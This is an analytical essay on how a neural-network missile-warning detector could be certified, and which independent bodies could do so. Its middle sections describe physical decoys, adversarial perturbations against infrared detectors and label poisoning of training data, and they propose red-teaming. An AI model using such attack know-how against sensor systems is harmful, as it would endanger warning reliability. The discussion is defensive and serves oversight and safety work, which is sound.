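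Aviation handles security in two separate documents. DO-326A sets out a security process for certifying aircraft, and DO-356A supplies the methods. They address "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", which includes malware and the modification of electronic information. According to GlobalSpec's catalogue of engineering standards, this definition excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024) replaced the European edition of DO-326A but addresses the same kind of threat. ASTM's *F3532*, a security practice for small aircraft, includes states in its definition of malicious actors. DASA's *Cyber Security* recommends DO-326A and DO-356A for Australian defence aircraft.

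The NRC's cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.54, requires operators of American nuclear power plants to protect important computers and networks against cyber attacks "up to and including the design basis threat". The design basis threat is an official description of the attackers a plant must be able to withstand, and some of its details are secret.

The surety rules give the most attention to sabotage. An NSCCA checks for malicious code, and the verifiers must protect their own work from sabotage. The Department of the Air Force calls for an independent evaluation of any program that loads critical software or data without approved protection for it. But to test normal operation, the verifiers must use data that "accurately represents operational use". This is a sensible way to find ordinary faults, but it provides another sample of typical inputs.

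### A true record of a false scene

These rules would help protect the detector against someone who altered its weight file or sent the ground station a forged message. For example, the satellite could attach to each message an authentication code calculated with a secret key. The ground station would repeat the calculation and reject any message whose code did not match.

A decoy works differently, because it changes what is in front of the sensor. Suppose an opponent places a rocket-like heat source where the satellite will detect it. The satellite measures the heat correctly, its message carries a valid code, the checksum on the weight file matches, and the program runs exactly as the verifiers approved. The detector then scores the track at 0.97. Every security check has passed, and a log would show no intrusion because none occurred.

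The definition in DO-326A almost explicitly excludes decoys, since they are physical and involve no unauthorised access. That exclusion is reasonable for most aircraft systems, but deceiving a missile warning sensor from outside may be easier than breaking into a classified network.

### How infrared detectors perform under attack

No published study tests a missile warning detector against an adversary, but researchers have studied attacks on infrared cameras used to detect cars and pedestrians. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary detectors with ones trained to resist attack. The table shows results for one widely used detector on road scenes. The scores run from 0 to 100 and fall when the detector misses objects, reports objects that aren't there or puts them in the wrong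 place.

| Images | Ordinary detector | Best-defended detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 81.6 | 73.9 |
| With random noise or blur | 52 to 63 | 52 to 65 |
| With small changes chosen to cause errors | 8 to 13 | 67 to 71 |

A developer who tested the ordinary detector only with random noise would conclude that it lost about a third of its performance in bad conditions, but changes chosen to fool it removed more than four-fifths of its performance. The results were similar for three other detectors and two other sets of images, where every ordinary detector scored below 20 under each of the five attacks in the main comparison.

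The defence works well against the attacks tested, but the defended detector is worse on unaltered images. If the scores are averaged according to how common each kind of image is, the defended detector does better overall only if at least about 12% of images come from an attacker. In missile warning, almost none of the 10,000 harmless tracks a day would come from an opponent, so the undefended network would probably raise fewer false alarms. But in a real attack every launch would come from an opponent, and the same network would have to handle those launches too.

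Infrared detectors can also fail without an adversary. In *WiSE-OD*, Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025) tested a pedestrian detector on images with 14 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog. Its score fell from about 94 on the original images to an average of 56, ranging from 92 for the mildest kind of damage to zero for the worst. An opponent who could choose the conditions would choose the worst, so the average would be a poor guide to how the detector would perform against one. Combining the detector's weights with those of a model trained on ordinary photographs raised the average to 75 and slightly improved performance on undamaged images, so improving robustness does not always reduce accuracy.

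Warning satellites look for small targets, and detection of these may be easier to disrupt. *Lightweight Deep Unfolding Networks with Enhanced Robustness for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports that three networks designed for such targets stopped detecting them once random noise reached a certain level, although a fourth still performed well.

These results are only suggestive for the example detector, which classifies tracks of 30 numbers, not whole images. The chosen changes in the road scenes were also digital edits made after the camera had taken the image. An opponent would have to break into the warning system to make such edits, which the security rules are designed to prevent. But Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which physical objects fooled infrared detectors of pedestrians and vehicles, so the weakness is not confined to digital edits.

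### Guarantees about small changes

Formal verification can prove that a network's answer will not change as long as each pixel changes by less than a stated amount. Researchers chose to study small pixel changes partly because the results are easy to score, since a small enough change leaves the correct answer the same and nobody has to label the altered image. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, calls this problem a "toy game" that is useful for basic research but is not a model of real security problems.

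Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of a real system whose attackers would have to make changes too small to notice. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock the sign over. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it can change many pixels by far more than the usual limits allow.

They also tested the best available defence for a network that reads handwritten digits. That defence had withstood many attacks that made small changes to the images. When they altered only the background, leaving each digit legible, the network got every image wrong. Drawing a line at random across an image also caused errors, and typically took six attempts.

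A proof might show that a missile-warning system will still raise an alert when a recorded launch is changed by up to 1%. That proof does not cover a decoy that differs from the recording by more than 1%, and it guarantees a false alarm if the decoy differs by less. The proof helps only if everything that close to the recording is also a launch, and a decoy's designer would try to make that untrue.

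Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that users may read too much into the word "guaranteed", and that this is itself a security risk. If a warning crew were told that its detector was "certified robust", they might reasonably assume someone had tested it against decoys.

### Poisoned training data

An opponent with access to the training data could sabotage the detector before it was built. Changing the labels on some of the training tracks might be enough to make the network ignore launches with one particular pattern of brightness. The saboteur would not have to change the training program or the code that runs the network, so a reviewer could read both and find nothing wrong.

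Rebuilding the software would not help either, because a perfect rebuild from poisoned data would reproduce the sabotage bit for bit.

Altered training data would be hard to find by hand. If a saboteur had altered 1,000 of a year's 3.65 million training tracks, a reviewer who inspected 1,000 tracks at random would have about a 76% chance of seeing none of the altered ones. Two teams could label the tracks separately and investigate every disagreement, which would catch changed labels much more reliably. Verifiers could also keep their own test recordings from a source the developer never handled. The security rules could protect the training data if somebody counted it as part of the system. That protection would have to start in the developer's labelling office, perhaps years before the detector entered service.

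Access controls would not remove every risk, because opponents supply some of the data. Many recordings of real launches come from other countries' missile tests, and those countries decide what they test and when, so even authentic recordings can give a misleading picture of how a country would attack.

### Could an opponent fool the old software too?

Defenders of learned detectors can fairly point out that deception is an old problem. Gilmer and colleagues note that an adversary may be able to fool a hand-written program, and that camouflage and disguises fool people. In 1983, sunlight on clouds probably fooled the Soviet warning system, although nobody was trying to deceive it. If a decoy produced exactly the same 30 measurements as a missile, the sensor's limits would prevent any program that used only those measurements from telling them apart.

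So the detector only has to be as hard to fool as the software it replaces. One clear advantage of the old software is that a reviewer can read its rules and tell the crew what might fool it. An opponent who stole the code could learn the same thing, but the crew would at least know about the weakness. Learned systems can fail in ways that Gilmer and colleagues describe as counterintuitive and unlike the historical patterns of human or software mistakes.

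The Space Force could compare the two systems by hiring a red team, a group of specialists who play the opponent, and giving it equal time and resources to attack each one. The red team should not work for the developer, since by 2018 outside researchers had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. Gilmer and colleagues also suggest checking that a more powerful attacker never does worse than a weaker one in such tests. If a red team with a copy of the system's weights found fewer errors than a team without one, the first team probably hadn't tried hard enough.

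A second kind of sensor would make deception harder and more expensive, since an opponent would have to fool an infrared satellite and a radar in the same attack. But it would be wrong to multiply the two sensors' failure probabilities, as engineers do for independent accidents, because an opponent would plan for both sensors together.

### Certifying resistance to a stated threat

Suppose a red team tries 30 deceptions and none of them works. The usual rule for failure-free trials would put the failure probability below 10%. That bound is meaningless here because the next opponent's method is not a random draw from the red team's ideas, and a better deception could work every time.

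An authority could still certify a narrower claim that specifies which attacker the system is protected against, as IEC 62443 and the design basis threat do. Gilmer and colleagues argue that security claims should state the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and who moves first. The table gives invented entries for the example detector.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Cause a false alert, or delay a true one by more than a minute |
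| Knowledge | Understands the sensors in general, but has never had the weights or seen a score |
| Abilities | Can use physical decoys within stated limits, but cannot alter messages or training data |
| Timing | Can study the system's public record for two years while the model stays the same |
| Evidence | An independent red team with the same limits worked for six months and found no method that succeeded |

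This would let a commander ask intelligence analysts whether a particular country exceeded the limits. The developer would also know what to protect. For example, the weight file would have to be secret. Nobody should rely on secrecy alone, so a second red team should attack the detector with full knowledge of the weights.

The certificate could include a statistical limit on false alarms from clouds, fires and other natural events, because those events aren't designed to exploit the network, but it could not give a probability that the detector would recognise an attack that an opponent was trying to hide. The claim about deception would also have to lapse when its assumptions failed. For example, the first certificate in the table would no longer apply if someone stole the weight file, even though the detector had not changed.

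## Who could certify nuclear command and control software independently?

Somebody would have to issue a certificate for the example detector, and withdraw it if an opponent stole the weight file. The Space Force might want the detector in service by a fixed date, and its contractor would want to be paid, so the certifier must be able to turn both of them down. Five conditions make that more likely:

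- The law separates the certifier from whoever builds, buys or operates the system.
- The certifier has its own budget and experts.
- It can obtain any evidence it needs, including classified data.
- It can refuse approval, and a refusal keeps the system out of service.
- It reports to somebody outside the organisation it checks, such as Congress.

### How the civil regulators measure up

The FAA and the NRC meet most of these conditions, with some important gaps.

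| Condition | FAA | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Does not build or fly airliners, but belongs to the Department of Transportation and runs air traffic control itself | A commission of up to five members, outside any department |
| Budget and experts | Funded by Congress, but relies on manufacturers' employees for much of the work | Funded mostly by fees from the companies it regulates, with its own technical staff |
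| Access to evidence | Broad legal powers, but received information about the 737 MAX in fragments | Broad legal powers, and inspectors based at each power plant |
| Power to refuse | Can withhold certificates and ground aircraft | Can withhold licences and shut down reactors |
| Outside reporting | The transportation secretary and Congress | Congress and the public |

Until 1975 one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress created the NRC to separate the two jobs. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny wanted more outside scrutiny. Its *Commission Recommendations* proposed a committee of up to 15 people, including members of the public, that would report to the president and Congress at least once a year. Kemeny's commission also wanted a stronger role for the outside experts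 who review reactor safety for the NRC, but advised keeping them part-time because full-time federal employment might compromise their independence.

President Trump increased White House control over the NRC in 2025. He required it to send major rules to the White House for review, ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months, told it to cut its expert committee's work to the legal minimum, and dismissed one of its commissioners. Supporters argue that slow licensing had made reactors too expensive to build, and the deadline does not require the NRC to approve a reactor. But commissioners have less freedom to refuse an application if the president can dismiss them for it.

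The FAA's main weakness is that it depends on manufacturers, as became clear with the 737 MAX. The agency later stopped Boeing from issuing final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, then let it resume issuing some in September 2025.

Neither agency certifies military warning systems, and Congress would have to change the law before either could.

### Who approves what now

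Several bodies share the work of checking US nuclear systems.

| Body | What it approves or examines | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force Safety Center | Software in Air Force nuclear weapon systems, and the independence of the people who verify it | The Department of the Air Force |
| National Security Agency | Its own software in equipment it supplies, such as keys, codes and algorithms | The Department of Defense |
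| Department of Energy | Its own software in equipment it supplies | A separate department, responsible for designing and building warheads |
| Nuclear weapon system safety groups | Whether a complete weapon system meets the surety standards | The military services, with members from other agencies |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Whether weapons have had adequate tests and work in realistic conditions | The Department of Defense, with a duty to report to Congress |
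| Strategic Command | Requirements, operations and integration for nuclear command and control | The command that would use the weapons |

The Air Force Safety Center can withhold approval. A programme manager chooses the verifiers, but the Safety Center must agree that they are independent. It must also approve the programme's documents, and it decides which requirements apply. However, its own independence is limited because it belongs to the department that buys and operates the weapons. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) puts the service's own Chief of Safety in charge of overseeing nuclear surety.

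The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy certify software they produced themselves. The Air Force accepts their certificates only if it runs the software under the conditions in which they qualified it, including the same type of processor, clock rate, operating system and compiler. Such a rule would suit a neural network, whose decisions can change when it moves to different hardware, but it doesn't make the certifier independent of the software's author.

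The safety groups have a good procedure for handling disagreement. According to the Department of Defense's *Safety Documents Formats* (1996), a group states whether the weapon system meets the surety standards, and if it does not, the group can recommend that operations stop. Members who disagree write and sign a minority opinion. The military service must approve or reject every recommendation and give its reasons, which makes the group's objections hard to ignore even though the service can reject them. The service must also report each year on the recommendations it approved until it has carried them out. The department now cites a manual from 2014, so the details may have changed.

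Strategic Command has led the nuclear command and control enterprise since 2018, while an under secretary of defense oversees acquisition. Strategic Command knows what its commanders need from a warning system, but as a customer it would not be an independent certifier. Responsibilities also remained unclear enough for Congress to ask about them. Breaking Defense reported that the 2021 defence bill required a plan to defend these systems against cyber attack, including who would be responsible for what.

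### Who accepts missile warning software?

The 11th Space Warning Squadron accepted a delivery of FORGE, the new ground system, in September 2025. Its crews are well placed to judge whether the software is useful, but accepting software is different from certifying it. A squadron that needs a new system has reasons to accept one with known faults. FORGE may also need other approvals before it supports strategic warning, and some could be classified.

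NORAD's computers show what can go wrong when the buyer decides whether to accept a system. In 1978 GAO found that a new set of computers, known as 427M, lacked the capacity for NORAD's mission and that its management was badly fragmented. According to a later GAO summary, the Air Force took no effective action and accepted the deficient system in September 1979. Two months later, simulated attack data reached the live warning displays.

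The faults GAO had listed did not directly cause that false alarm. But a certifier who examined the system before it entered service might have asked why NORAD had nowhere else to run its tests.

### The shrinking test office

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the closest thing the Pentagon has to an independent examiner. Congress created it in 1983, and the director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. The office can criticise a weapon before full production begins, but cannot veto it.

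On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing-oversight office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) says a review found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. The individual services would still run their own tests.

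GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) is more worrying. Its table shows civilian posts falling from 89 to 30, then recovering to 45 by January 2026. (Elsewhere GAO gives a starting figure of 126, which may include vacant posts.) In the group for space and strategic weapons, posts fell from 14 to 3 before recovering to 9. The number of programmes the office oversees fell by less, from 265 to 173, so the number per post rose from three before the cuts to nearly six just after them, then fell to just under four in January. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

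They also lost access to evidence. According to a letter from members of the congressional armed services committees, which draws on the same audit (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), Hegseth had ended the office's support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that also managed the Pentagon's raw test data. For about two months, the office's staff could not use the institute's central data collection. They also had less access to secure rooms for classified work.

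Congress responded in section 904 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. According to the letter, the audit shows that the Pentagon is not meeting this requirement. A funding guarantee therefore depends on Congress's ability to enforce it.

On 30 July 2026 the director also restricted public access to 25 years of the office's unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed lists of weaknesses. That concern is reasonable for missile warning, because knowing a detector's blind spots would help an attacker. But Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law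 requires the office to publish these reports, and critics suspect that the real purpose is to avoid scrutiny.

### What outside auditors found at NORAD

GAO works for Congress, has its own budget and experts, and can examine classified programmes. But it cannot keep a system out of service, and its long involvement with NORAD shows how much that matters.

In December 1980, after the false alarms, the chairman of a House committee asked GAO what had gone wrong. GAO reported in May 1981 that eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices had shared the 427M programme in 1975, with only one of the offices at NORAD. In 1977 an Air Force review group recommended a single contracting manager, but the division that ran many of the contracts rejected this.

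The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had also made NORAD use standard military computers that were not designed for real-time work. NORAD spent nearly a quarter of its software resources making the standard programs work for warning, and had to postpone 49 warning requirements because the computers lacked capacity. GAO recommended an exemption in 1978, but NORAD still did not have one by 1981.

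Some things did improve. NORAD took control of all the contracts in September 1979. After the June 1980 alarms, it added a display showing its own command post what it was sending to the other command posts, and its commander became responsible for releasing every outgoing warning.

In 1985 GAO told Congress that false events had not stopped. NORAD's computers processed data slightly differently from those at other command posts, so officers at NORAD and at the other posts could have received different accounts of the same attack. Congress had recommended quarterly progress reports on the modernisation, and GAO found no evidence that anyone was submitting them.

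The problems continued into the 1990s. GAO's *Modernization Costs for NORAD Computers Understated* found that the Air Force was postponing requirements to meet its short-term cost and schedule goals, which raised the risk of further delays. GAO's *Costs to Modernize NORAD's Computer System Significantly Understated*, a summary of the same 1991 review, adds that nobody was accountable for the system as a whole.

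GAO had enough access and expertise to identify the capacity and management problems before the false alarms, but it could only publish its findings and hope that the Air Force or Congress would act on them.

### The fail-safe reviews

Congress has also ordered a broader review of the risk that somebody uses a nuclear weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. The model for the review was a commission chaired by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, credits the commission with more than 50 steps in 1992 to reduce these risks.

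The commission worked for the Pentagon but tried not to rely on the Pentagon's own opinions. It heard from experts outside government, used red teams and took account of dissenting views, according to the *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which campaigns to reduce nuclear risks. NTI found strong evidence that the Pentagon acted on one recommendation, adding coded locks to the weapons on ballistic missile submarines by about 1997. Much of the commission's report is still secret, and there is little public information about what happened to its advice on command and control.

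The defence act for fiscal year 2022 required a new independent review conducted in a similar way, and this one explicitly covered missile warning. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* quotes the Pentagon's commitment to include "integrated tactical warning/attack assessment systems" and lists false warning of an attack among the risks the review should reduce. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing, but does not describe the findings.

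A review of this kind can look at the whole chain from the satellite to the president, which a software certifier might neglect. But such reviews happen too rarely to replace a certifier. The two reviews were 32 years apart, and if a developer retrained the example detector every three years, about ten versions would enter service in that time.

### Boards and regulators in defence

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is an American example of permanent outside scrutiny. Congress created it in 1988 to oversee safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants. It has up to five members and its own engineers, some of them based at the plants. The board cannot close a plant, but the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject its formal recommendations.

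In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order restricting the board's access to information and staff. Congress responded by strengthening the board's legal right of access. The board would need a new remit to cover warning software, since its founding law excludes even the safety of nuclear weapons.

Britain gives its military regulators more power but keeps them inside the Ministry of Defence. It set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010, after a fire destroyed a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board.

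The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, a structured argument that it was safe to fly. BAE Systems had prepared it for the ministry, and another company, QinetiQ, had served as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. BAE had left many hazards unresolved without making this clear to the ministry, and QinetiQ had supported the work without checking it properly.

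QinetiQ was a separate company, so legal separation alone was not enough. An adviser to the missile warning programme could make the same mistake if the new detector replaced software that had worked for decades.

Britain's Military Aviation Authority sets safety rules, audits the services and can withhold approvals. It is now part of the Defence Safety Authority, as is the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, which oversees submarine reactors and nuclear weapons where ordinary safety law does not apply to the Ministry of Defence. Both regulators are outside the operational chain of command, but they ultimately answer to the same minister as the forces they regulate. The nuclear regulator deals with accidents and radiation, so judging whether a missile warning is true would be a very different job.

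| Body | Separate from the operator | Own budget and experts | Can refuse | Reports outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Safety Center | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Pentagon test office | Partly | Much reduced | No | Yes |
| GAO | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| UK Military Aviation Authority | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |

All five bodies can see classified evidence, although GAO and the safety board have sometimes had to overcome resistance to get access. The only American body in the table that can refuse approval is part of the service whose systems it approves.

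### A possible certifier, and the objections

Congress could combine the two by creating a small board like the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and requiring its approval before new warning software enters service. The defense secretary could overrule a refusal, but only in writing and with notice to Congress.

In 1990, a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell made a similar proposal for nuclear weapons. It advised the U.S. Congress to set up permanent red teams from the defense and energy departments, which would challenge the design and handling of each weapon and could take unresolved disputes directly to the two secretaries. The panel also proposed an advisory committee on surety that would report to both secretaries. Unlike the board suggested here, neither group would have been outside the departments that built and operated the weapons.

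A board can be independent without publishing everything. A new board could publish its decision and send the reasons to Congress in a classified report, because a public report could help an opponent design a decoy. GAO wrote a secret report on strategic warning systems in March 1980, and the existing safety board may see information about nuclear weapons when it needs to. Every additional person who knows the detector's weaknesses could still leak them. Outside researchers also could not check the board's work, so Congress would need cleared technical staff who could.

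Finding enough experts might be harder. Few people understand infrared sensors, neural networks and formal verification, and many of those who do probably work for the contractors or the military. The nuclear weapons laboratories deal with a similar shortage by having rivals check each other's work. *Title 10, §6117* of the U.S. Code requires the head of each laboratory and the commander of Strategic Command to make a yearly assessment of the weapons they are responsible for. It also provides for teams to challenge the laboratories' assessments, and each team includes experts from both of the other laboratories.

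A warning board could borrow specialists in the same way, perhaps from the weapons laboratories or from companies that had lost the contract, though it would have to watch for commercial grudges. It would also need some people from outside the field, because specialists who all use the same attack simulator could easily miss the same gap.

Military commanders might object that they are responsible for the warning and so should decide which software to use, and that waiting for approval could leave crews with a detector that an opponent had learned to fool. An emergency rule could let the commander use a retrained version at once if the old one kept running beside it and the permission expired after, say, 90 days. The board would review the new version during that time, and Congress would be told how often commanders used the exception.

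It is also unclear which commander that would be. The Space Force runs the satellites and ground stations, NORAD assesses attacks for the United States and Canada, and Strategic Command depends on those assessments. A board would give them one place to take a safety dispute, but Canada would need a say in it, since its leaders receive the same warnings. The board could not fix the faults it found. GAO accurately described the faults at NORAD for years while responsibility for correcting them remained divided, so Congress would have to name one official who must answer each of the board's refusals.
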